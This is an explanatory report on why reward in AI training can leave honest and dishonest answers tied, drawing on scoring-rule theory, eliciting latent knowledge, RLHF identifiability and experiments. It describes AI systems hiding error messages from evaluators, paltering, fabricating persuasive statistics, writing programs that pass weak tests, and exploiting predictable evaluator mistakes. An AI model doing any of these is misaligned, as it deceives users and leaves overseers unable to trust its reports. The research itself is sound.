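# When honest and dishonest answers earn the same reward in AI training

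## What does it mean for honesty to be only tied for best?

Companies train AI chatbots in stages. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word across a large amount of text. Developers then shape how it answers people, often by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a person or a program standing in for one gives each answer a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward.

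Developers would like this reward to favour honest answers, which it can do strictly or weakly. A behaviour is *strictly optimal* if it earns more expected reward than every alternative, where "expected" means averaged over the questions and outcomes that might come up. It is *weakly optimal* if no alternative earns more but at least one earns the same. Two behaviours with the same expected reward form a *tie*. Honesty can therefore earn the highest expected reward while some form of dishonesty earns just as much.

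The training algorithm estimates whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would raise the expected reward, and moves the parameter in that direction. Where neither would change the reward, the algorithm has no direction to follow. A tie can create a *flat region*, a set of parameter settings over which the training objective doesn't change. Training can bring a model to this region, but the objective doesn't determine where in the region the model ends up. The model's position is then *unidentifiable*, meaning that several candidates fit the training data and objective equally well, and more data of the same kind won't help. The result depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it end up with one solution among those that fit equally well. This can include the starting point of training or a leaning towards simpler solutions.

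### Honest answers and truthful answers

This report distinguishes "truthful" from "honest", although the two are near-synonyms in ordinary speech. A *truthful* answer is in fact true, whatever the model believes, while an *honest* answer reports what the model believes most likely. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a football referee who must rely on his linesmen to judge whether a player was offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. When they mistakenly report offside and the referee repeats their call, he is being honest but his call is false, and nobody in his position could have done better.

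Friedl and colleagues then imagine a referee who thinks his linesmen have taken bribes, when in fact they are trustworthy and never err. They correctly report that a goal was onside, but he discounts the report and disallows the goal. His call is honest but false, this time because his own beliefs are wrong. If he had kept his suspicion to himself and passed on the linesmen's report, which he didn't believe, to avoid a quarrel, his call would have been truthful but dishonest.

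Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, so anyone who wants to measure their honesty needs a working substitute. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treat a model's answer to a neutral question, asked without pressure, as its belief, provided that its answers to related questions agree. They then give the model a reason to say something false and count a lie whenever its statement contradicts that belief. They measure accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the facts. Across 27 models, accuracy rose consistently with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Much stronger models have since replaced those, so the scores are out of date, but a model that knows more will still appear more honest on a test that only counts correct answers.

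Sometimes a model has no belief to report. Ren and colleagues use a separate category, "no belief", for a model whose neutral answers conflict. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) goes further and calls honesty "operationally undefined" wherever researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a system assesses to be true. The discussion below covers only cases where it makes sense to ask whether a model is honest.

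The distinction between fact and belief also affects what a model learns. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a kind of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) in which a model answers a factual question and then, in a second turn, admits whether its answer was true. The hope is that this habit carries over to other situations, including questions about objectives the model has been hiding. To test whether the admissions need to match the facts or the model's beliefs, the paper used difficult questions that the model got wrong in ten trials out of ten, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. The model apparently believed these wrong answers. The carry-over mostly disappeared when the trained admissions matched the facts and contradicted the belief, but most of it came back when they matched the belief instead. A plausible reading is that rewarding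 a model for true statements it does not believe gives it practice in misreporting itself.

Developers can still reward honesty without looking inside a model. Suppose an infallible video review checks every call after the match, and the referee earns a bonus for each one he got right. He doesn't know the truth when he makes a call, so the best way to earn his bonus is to say what he thinks is most likely, which is the honest call. A reward for truth can therefore make honesty the best policy without anyone observing a belief. Whether it makes honesty the *only* best policy depends on how the scoring works.

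### One belief, scored in two ways

Suppose a model is 70% sure that the answer to a question is "yes", and it reports its confidence in "yes" as a number *q* between 0 and 1. The honest report is *q* = 0.70. The evaluator later learns the right answer and can score the report against it.

One simple scheme rewards only the verdict. A *q* above 0.5 counts as "yes", a *q* below 0.5 counts as "no", and the model earns 1 point for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one. If "yes" is right with probability 0.7, reports of 0.51, 0.70 and 0.99 all earn 0.7 points on average. The scheme discourages a false verdict, since any *q* below 0.5 earns only 0.3 on average, but it rewards every *q* above 0.5 equally.

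The alternative is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. It is the negative squared error: the evaluator writes 1 if the answer turns out to be "yes" and 0 if it turns out to be "no", subtracts the stated confidence, squares the difference and puts a minus sign in front. For the model in the example, the expected score is

−[0.7 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.3 × *q*²], which simplifies to −(*q* − 0.7)² − 0.21.

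The last term comes from uncertainty and is the same for every report. The squared term penalizes misreporting and is zero only at *q* = 0.7.

| Stated confidence in "yes" | Expected score, verdict only | Expected score, Brier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.3 | −0.300 |
| 0.51 | 0.7 | −0.246 |
| 0.70 (honest) | 0.7 | −0.210 |
| 0.99 | 0.7 | −0.294 |

The verdict-only score has a slope of zero everywhere between 0.5 and 1, while the Brier score slopes upward towards 0.7 from both sides. If a model starts out overconfident at 0.99, the adjustment step steadily moves it back towards 0.7 under the Brier score but doesn't move it under the verdict-only score.

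A *scoring rule* assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule *proper* if a forecaster who believes *Q* can never expect to do better by announcing some other forecast *P*, which makes honesty at least weakly optimal. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a worse expected score, which makes honesty strictly optimal. The verdict-only score, which they call the zero-one score, is proper but not strictly proper. The Brier score is strictly proper. Their version of it adds up the squared error over both outcomes, which doubles every Brier figure in the table but doesn't change the ranking.

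The idea predates machine learning, and Gneiting and Raftery trace it to at least 1952. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), in the 1970s it became a principled way to grade forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology, and Leonard Savage's 1971 paper made it a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

A theorem of Savage's, which Gneiting and Raftery made rigorous, explains where the flat stretch comes from. It uses a curve showing the score an honest forecaster can expect for each belief *p*. Under the verdict-only rule, the curve is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, which makes a V with two straight arms. Under the Brier score it is −*p*(1 − *p*), a rounded bowl. If a forecaster believes *p* but announces *q*, her expected score is the height, at *p*, of the line that touches the curve at *q*. On the straight arm of the V, the same line touches at 0.51,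 0.70 and 0.99, so those three reports earn the same. On the bowl, each point has its own touching line, which lies below the curve everywhere else, so a dishonest report has a lower expected score than an honest one. A regular scoring rule (one that meets a mild technical condition on infinite scores) is proper exactly when its curve is convex, meaning that it never bends downward. It is strictly proper exactly when the curve also has no straight pieces, which are where an honest report ties with a nearby dishonest one.

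A strictly proper scoring rule would remedy this, but it requires the model to state probabilities, and Friedl and colleagues point out that chatbots mostly make plain assertions. The rule also requires the true outcome, which is harder to supply because people most want a model's honest opinion on questions they cannot answer themselves.

### Where ties come from

An evaluator can only reward differences that she can see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI agent that installs software on a user's computer while the evaluator reads only the log. The agent can add a suffix to its command that discards any error messages. When the installation succeeds, there are no errors to discard, so the log is the same with or without the suffix, and the evaluator can't tell the two cases apart however many comparisons she makes. Her feedback determines only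 an average of their values, weighted by how likely she thinks each one was. Lang and colleagues show that a reward function giving arbitrarily high value to success with the suffix fits her feedback as well as the true one does. If she saw everything that happened, her choices would determine the total reward of every course of events up to a constant, under the paper's model of how people choose. With only the log, no learning algorithm can find the true reward "without further assumptions or inductive biases".

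In other cases the difference would be visible, but the situations that reveal it never occur in training. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault monitored by a camera. The developers train a component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using only scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. One possible reporter translates what the system has worked out about the vault into plain language. Another says what a person watching the video would conclude. Friedl and colleagues call this second reporter the *evaluation simulator* (in the original it is the "human simulator"). If the people who supply the answers never make a mistake, the two reporters give the same answers throughout training. They therefore have what Christiano and colleagues call "identical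 loss", where loss is the error that training is meant to reduce. Their answers differ only when a thief has tampered with the camera well enough to fool a viewer.

Friedl and colleagues give a version closer to current practice, in which an engineer labels pieces of computer code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label is right, a model that has learned to predict correctness and a model that has learned to predict the engineer's opinion are both optimal on that data. The two will disagree about code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues also prove that perfect feedback cannot by itself rule out the second kind of model. Unlike the tie in the software log, this one would break if the developers could add the right examples to the training set, but they lack trustworthy labels for those examples.

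Ties can also arise in games. In the training method known as debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, who picks a winner, so the reward for honesty depends on what the opponent does. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and it is *weak* if some player could deviate alone and earn the same reward. Suppose a win earns 1 point and a loss earns 0, and two honest debaters each win half the time, averaging 0.5. Then one of them switches to defending a falsehood. If the honest opponent can always expose it, the deviator's average drops to 0, and honesty by both players is an equilibrium that isn't weak. If every rebuttal meets a plausible counter-rebuttal until the judge can only guess at random, the deviator still averages 0.5. Honesty by both players is then a weak equilibrium, and there may be other equilibria in which neither player is honest.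 If the judge sides with the falsehood six times in ten, the deviator averages 0.6, and honesty by both players is not an equilibrium.

A tie in a game is less stable than the other ties because the reward can change. Once one debater has drifted into falsehood without losing reward, the other faces a different strategy, and honesty may no longer be the best reply. But the designer sets the payoffs and may be able to choose better ones. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on what debate could accomplish, proposes an alternative set.

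### A tie is different from an incentive to deceive

In all of these cases, dishonesty earns the same reward as honesty. It can also earn more, which is a different problem. Suppose the evaluator marks 1,000 answers and on 20 of the questions always accepts a popular misconception as correct. A model that honestly reports correct beliefs gets 980 points, while an evaluation simulator gets all 1,000, so the objective favours the simulator outright. Christiano and colleagues say that in the diamond example, if the human ever makes a mistake, training favours the reporter that copies it. The earlier post *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* stated the condition slightly more carefully, as *predictable* errors in the training data.

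The argument depends on the mistakes being predictable. If the same evaluator made her 20 mistakes at random, nobody could tell in advance where they would fall, so the best guess about her verdict would still be the true answer, and both models would average 980. Friedl and colleagues say that an evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if, given what the model can observe, the most likely truth and the most likely verdict sometimes differ. They prove, under some technical assumptions, that when such mistakes occur in training, every model that performs optimally there is dishonest.

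The same behaviour can earn the same reward as honesty in one case and more in another. In the software example, the suffix that discards error messages doesn't change the log of a successful installation. When the installation fails, the log shows an error without the suffix and nothing with it. An evaluator who takes silence as a sign of success will score the silent log higher. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which a policy gains reward by making the evaluator overestimate how well things went. A sufficiently suspicious evaluator removes the incentive to hide errors in this example, but she still can't tell which successful runs used the suffix.

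When honest and dishonest answers earn the same reward, training doesn't push a model to lie, but it doesn't push it to be honest either, so something else has to determine which it does. The blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* says that an AI with no reason to choose between telling the truth and telling people what they believe is true may "just flip a coin". The developers may not find out which kind of model they have, because the honest model and the simulator, which tells people what they believe, give the same answers during training and earn the same scores. A perfect record on checkable questions is therefore equally good evidence for both, even though the two will differ later on a question nobody can check.

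A tie is also fragile. In the 70% example, suppose the evaluator slightly favors confident answers, adding 0.01 × *q* points to the reward. Under the Brier score, the best report moves only from 0.700 to 0.705. Under the verdict-only score, it moves to 1.00, complete certainty, and it would do so even if the bias were a thousand times weaker, because nothing else in the reward counteracts it.

When honesty is only tied for best, a small correction is likewise enough to break the tie in its favor. Adding the Brier score to the verdict-only score with a weight of 0.01, without the preference for confidence, makes 0.70 the unique best report. When dishonesty already earns more, the correction must be large enough to outweigh the gain. In this example, computing either correction requires knowing, at least some of the time, whether the answer really was "yes".

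## Where does human feedback leave honest and dishonest answers with equal reward?

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic description of RLHF. The researchers hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to imitate such examples on about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked alternative answers to 33,000 prompts. These rankings were used to train the reward model, a network that predicts human preference and whose predictions serve as the reward. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts without human labels, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted it using the reward model's scores.

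This procedure can reward honest answers more than dishonest ones when evaluators can check them. A contractor can compare a summary with its source, for example. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from a supplied text, the resulting model made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Ties between honest and dishonest answers appear when the contractor can't make that sort of check. They can arise when she looks at the answers, when her choices become a reward, and when training picks among answers with the same reward.

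### What the evaluator doesn't see

In the software example from Lang and colleagues, an evaluator reads a log that looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages during a successful installation. They model her as someone who observes *o*, forms a belief about what happened, and values the observation at the average worth of the possibilities. If *G*(*s*) is the true worth of a course of events *s*, and *B*(*s* | *o*) is the probability she gives it after observing *o*, that average is

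Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) × *G*(*s*), summed over every *s* that could have happened.

Her comparisons between logs depend only on these averages. Ordinary RLHF treats her comparisons as if she had seen everything, so the reward model assigns a log's average to every course of events that produces that log. Suppressing the errors therefore earns the same reward as leaving them alone.

A cleverer method might use her beliefs to try to infer the true values from her feedback. Suppose she sees a successful log and thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent ran the plain command and a 20% chance that it suppressed errors. She values the plain run at 10 and the suppressed one at 5, so she rates the log at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. But she would give the same rating if she valued the plain run at 5 and the suppressed one at 25. Adding any amount *t* to the suppressed run's value and subtracting *t*/4 from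 the plain run's leaves her feedback unchanged, and when *t* exceeds 4, the inferred reward is higher for the suppressed run.

Lang and colleagues characterise every such alternative. A candidate fits all the evaluator's comparisons exactly when it equals the true *G* plus a constant plus some *G*′ that meets two conditions. *G*′ must average to zero under her beliefs for every possible observation, and it must be a sum of rewards for the individual states that the system passes through. They call the set of these *G*′ the *ambiguity*. If the ambiguity contains only zero, her comparisons determine the worth of every course of events up to a constant, even though she never saw any of them in full.

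Requiring *G*′ to be a sum of state rewards can remove the ambiguity entirely. In another of their examples, an agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default log shows nothing both when the second installation succeeds and when the agent skips it, so the evaluator can't tell the two cases apart from the log. But no assignment of rewards to individual states produces the one change that would cancel out in her expectations, so her comparisons leave no ambiguity. Hidden events can therefore cause ties, but in some cases the evaluator's other observations give her enough information to prevent them.

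Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator in four versions of the two installation problems. Ordinary RLHF learned a suboptimal policy (the rule a model or agent uses to choose what to do) in all four. A method given the evaluator's exact beliefs learned the best policy in three. In the fourth, the remaining ambiguity let it learn to hide errors. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, which Lang and colleagues attributed to luck.

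Nobody knows a real evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values, but their proof assumes that the ambiguity is zero. Where some ambiguity remains, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests using prior knowledge of what human-like values look like to choose among the remaining candidates, which would mean that the developers supply the inductive bias themselves.

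A tie can also arise between policies that look different to the evaluator. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem for language-model agents whose evaluators look mainly at the final outcome. The reward a policy receives is its true worth plus the evaluator's error. A worse policy can therefore match or beat a better one only if the evaluator's error raises its reward, relative to the better policy's, by at least the difference in their true worth. The two policies tie only when these amounts are exactly equal, so a slightly more or less gullible evaluator would break the tie. The tie over suppressed errors is more robust because the two logs are identical, and the evaluator could not tell them apart even if she changed her standards.

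When ordinary RLHF prefers a worse policy, that policy may not be deceptive. Lang and colleagues prove that, when events fully determine the observations, such a policy either inflates the evaluator's opinion of it or sacrifices some actual performance to stop her underestimating it. They call this second behavior *overjustification* and compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next. The advisor isn't misled but would have preferred a shorter account.

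Evaluators can be uncertain even when no log is hidden from them. *RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF goes wrong wherever people are significantly uncertain, including about the future. Someone who reads every word of a chatbot's investment advice still has to rate it before she knows how the investment will turn out.

### What comparisons leave open

Suppose now that the evaluator sees everything she needs. Her comparisons still don't determine the reward completely. RLHF usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If *r*(*x*, *a*) is the reward for answer *a* to prompt *x*, then

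P(evaluator prefers *a* to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−[*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)]).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Now add an amount *c*(*x*), which may differ from prompt to prompt, to the reward of every answer to *x*. The gap becomes

[*r*(*x*, *a*) + *c*(*x*)] − [*r*(*x*, *b*) + *c*(*x*)] = *r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*).

The added amount cancels, so the probabilities stay the same and no number of comparisons can reveal *c*(*x*).

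This is harmless because the model chooses the answer and not the prompt. Let π(*a* | *x*) be the probability that it gives answer *a*. Its expected reward on prompt *x* is

Σ π(*a* | *x*) × [*r*(*x*, *a*) + *c*(*x*)] = Σ π(*a* | *x*) × *r*(*x*, *a*) + *c*(*x*),

since the probabilities add up to 1. Every policy gains the same *c*(*x*), and whichever policy was best before is still best. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves that the same holds when training also penalises the model for leaving the reference model. In practice engineers pick a convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, re-centre the rewards before the last stage of training.

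*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general theory. It sorts reward functions into groups whose members would all produce the same data. Even infinite data can't show which member of the right group is the true reward, so the reward is only *partially identifiable*. Whether this matters depends on how the reward will be used. A developer who only wants an optimal policy can use any reward function in the group if they all have the same optimal policies.

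For Bradley-Terry comparisons between complete sequences of events, they prove that the data determine the reward except for two kinds of change. *Potential shaping* adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving, so every total shifts by the same constant. This constant is the counterpart of *c*(*x*), but it must be the same everywhere because they allow comparisons between different starting points. A chatbot's evaluator compares answers to one prompt, so *c*(*x*) can vary between prompts. The other change alters the reward for events that can't occur in the training environment. Neither change affects which policy is best in that environment.

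The freedom to assign any reward to events that can't occur becomes dangerous when the model moves to an environment where they can. Skalse and colleagues note that if training and deployment reach very different states, the learned reward in deployment will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias. For a chatbot, the corresponding risk comes from questions unlike any that the evaluators judged, where an evaluation simulator can also answer differently from an honest model.

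The theorem also relies on evaluators being inconsistent in a particular way. The learner infers how much better one option is from how often evaluators pick the worse one. If evaluators always picked the better option, the learner could infer only which option is better, not by how much. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data are unlikely to follow the assumed process exactly.

### An even split between truth and falsehood

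Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap gives

*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*) = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the share of evaluators who prefer *a*. Let *a* be true and *b* false, and suppose the evaluators split 50-50. The gap is ln 1, which is zero, and the two answers have the same reward.

In the harmless case of a prompt-only shift, many reward functions fit the data, but all have the same best policy. An even split instead fixes the reward gap at zero and leaves many policies tied for best. A model that gives the true answer with probability *q* and the false one otherwise earns *q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × *r* = *r*, whatever *q* is. Collecting more comparisons only makes the developers more certain that the gap is zero. How *q* changes during training then depends on other things, such as the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

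Evaluators may split evenly between two answers because they are all guessing, or because half know the right answer and half firmly believe a misconception. In both cases, the reward model learns to give the two answers equal reward. Developers could distinguish the cases by recording how confident each evaluator was, but a plain choice between two answers doesn't include that information.

Real data will rarely split exactly in half. If 100 evaluators choose at random, the share preferring the true answer will typically miss 50% by about 5 percentage points. A 55-45 split produces a reward gap of 0.2, and chance decides which answer it favours. The reward model can also add differences of its own. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for "a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament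 has singles and doubles events. One popular reward model scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, although both had won. It scored Jack Sock, who hadn't won, at −18.8, slightly above Farah.

Viswanathan and colleagues call a reward model *oversensitive* if it gives different scores to equally good answers. They prove that a model can do this even when it ranks every better answer above every worse one. Standard tests mostly miss this because they count only one answer as best. The "Ties" subset of *RewardBench 2* (2025) is an exception. It checks, among other things, whether the gap in scores between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

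These stray differences matter because a language model can learn to exploit them. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of a reward for following instructions and an irrelevant reward for style, and it pursued style at the expense of the instructions. When they grouped similar rewards together and gave each group a single score, the model kept its ability to follow instructions. Grouping is the right solution when a model is asked to name a Wimbledon champion, since nobody minds which one it names. When evaluators can't tell a true answer from a false one, grouping would at best restore the tie, so the model would lose an accidental reason to lie but still have no reason to be honest.

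### Four answers about a flat

Evaluators also give honest and dishonest answers equal reward when some facts are easy to check and others aren't. For example, a user might ask a chatbot what to know about a flat before renting it. The chatbot has read the advertisement, which says the building has no lift, and a surveyor's report, which describes damp in the back wall. It believes both, but the evaluator has only the advertisement.

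Suppose evaluators prefer a statement they can confirm to one they can't check in 88% of comparisons, and prefer one they can't check to one they can refute just as often. Between two statements they can't check, they split evenly. If we set the reward for an uncheckable statement at zero, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the following rewards.

| Statement | True? | Can the evaluator check it? | Reward |
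|---|---|---|---|
| "The building has no lift." | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| "The back wall is damp." | Yes | No | 0 |
| "The surveyor found no damp." | No | No | 0 |
| "The building has a lift." | No | Yes | −2 |

The feedback does some good because it penalizes the lie about the lift and gives the highest reward to a true statement. But reporting the damp earns the same reward as denying it.

Suppose the model can give longer answers, and an answer's reward is the sum of the rewards for its statements. "No lift" earns 2. Adding "the back wall is damp" earns nothing more, and neither does adding "the surveyor found no damp". So the model earns 2 whether it reports the damp, denies it or leaves it out. Leaving it out is the awkward case, because each statement in the answer is honest but the user still rents a damp flat.

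If the advertisement contains 20 checkable facts and the answer has room for five, there are 15,504 possible selections, and each earns 10 under this scoring. They may include both a fair picture and the most flattering one available. A model with an aim of its own could choose the selection that best serves that aim without losing any reward, a worry known as the exploitable search problem.

Misleading someone with true statements is called *paltering*, and some evidence suggests that RLHF increases it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF on a benchmark called Marketplace. After RLHF, paltering was more common, as were empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims. More than 80% of responses received the top rating for user satisfaction, an increase of 48% over the baseline. Since ratings and misleading language rose together, an exact tie in reward between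 honest and misleading answers seems unlikely to explain the change. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of paltering on the ratings, which may have risen partly because of other changes in the answers.

### When the tie tips towards deception

The best-known experiment on RLHF and deception, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used models that are now several generations old. The paper distinguished three rewards: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the automatic score used in training. It tested whether training on the automatic score would improve the answers or only people's opinion of them.

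In the programming task, a program earned the training reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because their evaluators, ten computing students with ten minutes per program, mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. A broken program that passes both tests therefore earns the same reward as a correct one. Correct programs are presumably harder to find, and if a model first learns to write broken programs that pass, the reward doesn't push it toward correct ones.

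In the other task, the model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It chose between two options and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes each to decide which option was right. Wen and colleagues used two reward models for training, one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and the other to preferences from ChatbotArena, where users compare answers from different chatbots.

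| Task and training reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The trained models made up statistics that evaluators found convincing, picked out quotations that seemed to support wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the gaps in the training reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

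A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how typical the set-up was. It found that in the question-answering task the reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. The reward model therefore had no way to tell a right answer from a wrong one and could not give more reward for correctness, so the main thing left to reward was a more persuasive argument. The model in training received only the opening of each passage, which in roughly 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to settle the question.

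Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy exceeded 70%. When they used the newer model and prompts but left the passages missing or cut short, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the improvement came from access to the passage, as one would expect if the original reward could not separate true from false.

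Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because people in a hurry can't check long documents either. That is true of many evaluators, but a developer who cared about accuracy would be unlikely to withhold the passage from the model that has to answer. The question-answering results are therefore weak evidence about normal RLHF, but better evidence about what happens when truth has no effect on the reward. The programming result is less in doubt. Chandna and colleagues found that training had truncated about a third of the problem descriptions, which may have inflated the effect, but they didn't rerun that experiment or repeat any of the human evaluations.

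When evaluators can't tell which of two answers is true, a much weaker influence than a missing passage can lead to one earning more reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives conditions under which preference data biases the learned reward, and under which that bias makes the model agree more uncritically with users. If evaluators can't tell which answer is true but choose the more agreeable one 51% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that answer a reward advantage of 0.04, which is enough to break the tie.

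## Can perfect feedback on checkable questions single out the honest model?

With human feedback, honest answers earned no more reward than dishonest ones because evaluators overlooked something, had to guess or ran out of time. Developers could try to avoid this by training a model only on questions that evaluators can answer with confidence, and by grading every answer correctly. They would then hope that the model stays honest on questions nobody can check. Christiano and colleagues named the underlying problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a model to report what it has worked out but doesn't show in its ordinary output.

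### The diamond and the two reporters

The AI system that guards their diamond relies on a *predictor*, which takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, such as locking a door, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage looks best. But footage can look good either because the diamond is safe or because a thief has put a picture of it in front of the lens. To predict accurately what a blocked camera will show, the predictor must in some way represent that something is blocking it. The reporter uses the predictor's internal calculations to produce its answers.

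To describe the two possible reporters exactly, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the evaluator both reason with *Bayesian networks*. These networks consist of variables, arrows showing which variables influence which, and probabilities that change as observations come in. The evaluator's network might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

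The honest reporter, or *direct translator*, searches those points for the diamond and gives its location in the evaluator's terms. The evaluation simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, then uses the evaluator's own network to work out what she would conclude from them. The two therefore earn the same reward on every scene she understands.

If the developers end up with the simulator, it will say the diamond is safe under any plan that would fool a viewer. A search for plans with reassuring answers will again tend to select plans that tamper with the camera.

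### Would harder questions break the tie?

The developers could add harder scenes until the simulator makes a mistake. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the camera's software has 100 vulnerabilities that a person could think of. A trusted operator thinks of three, exploits one of them and labels the resulting scene herself. A colleague who watches the footage thinks only of three others and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that simulates the colleague gives the same wrong answer, and training penalises it.

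A better simulator predicts what an extremely thorough viewer would conclude after checking all 100 vulnerabilities, so its answers on this test match the operator's labels as often as the honest reporter's do. It fails only when a plan depends on something nobody knows, such as an obscure fact about transistors that lets an attacker corrupt the system's memory. The operator can't create such a case for training without already knowing the fact.

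Christiano and colleagues then let AI assistants teach the operator new science. She can now stage and label more scenes, but a model could also simulate an evaluator who has learned the same science. The tie disappears only if people can learn everything relevant that the predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues doubt that people can always do this with reasonable resources, because training a network to predict well may take far fewer resources than producing explanations that people can follow.

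Better questions still help, because each improvement reduces the range of cases in which the two reporters disagree. A simulator of a very well-informed evaluator would also mislead people less often than a simulator of a hurried one. But Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails, however rare, so their argument doesn't estimate how often a real model would turn out to be a simulator.

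### From the vault to a diagram

Friedl and colleagues turned this argument into theorems using *causal influence diagrams*, which are Bayesian networks with added variables for the agent's decisions and its utilities, or rewards. In their code example, the variables include whether a piece of code is correct (*Y*), the model's answer (*D*), the engineer's verdict (*E*) and the reward (*U*), which is 1 if *D* matches *E* and 0 otherwise. An arrow runs from *Y* to *E* when the engineer can tell whether the code works, but not when a flaw is too subtle for her to detect. In that case, her verdict depends only on what she can see.

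One diagram shows the world as it is, and a second shows the world as the model represents it. The second diagram determines which answer is honest. The developers see only some of the variables, so the reward can depend only on those.

The theorems rely mainly on two further definitions. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of situations if it follows an optimal policy in every one of them. No real model meets that standard, so the theorems describe what training would produce if it fully succeeded. *Goal-environment ambiguity* exists when two different goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation. An agent with either goal could then earn the maximum reward, and the developers couldn't tell from its training behaviour which goal it had.

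### When the engineer's mistakes are predictable

In Theorem 5.1, Friedl and colleagues show that learnable (predictable) mistakes in the training verdicts make every robustly capable agent dishonest. The reward depends on matching the verdict, so where the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth, an optimal policy gives the most likely verdict. A sufficiently capable model has accurate beliefs, so it knows this answer is probably false, which makes giving it dishonest.

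Suppose the engineer reviews three kinds of broken code. The honest answer is "incorrect" each time, but the expected reward depends on how often she misses the flaw.

| Flaw | Chance that she calls the code correct | Reward for "incorrect" | Reward for "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing bracket | 0% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| A date function that treats 1900 as a leap year | 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Two processes that occasionally overwrite each other's data | 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

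Only the third flaw leads to a learnable mistake. If the evaluator misses the leap-year error 40% of the time, honesty still earns more reward as long as the model can't tell which reviews will go wrong. But if the model notices that she always misses the error in functions longer than 200 lines, the same mistakes become learnable, and answering "correct" earns a reward of 1.0 on those functions. A model that notices more about its evaluator can therefore have an incentive to be dishonest that a less observant model lacks.

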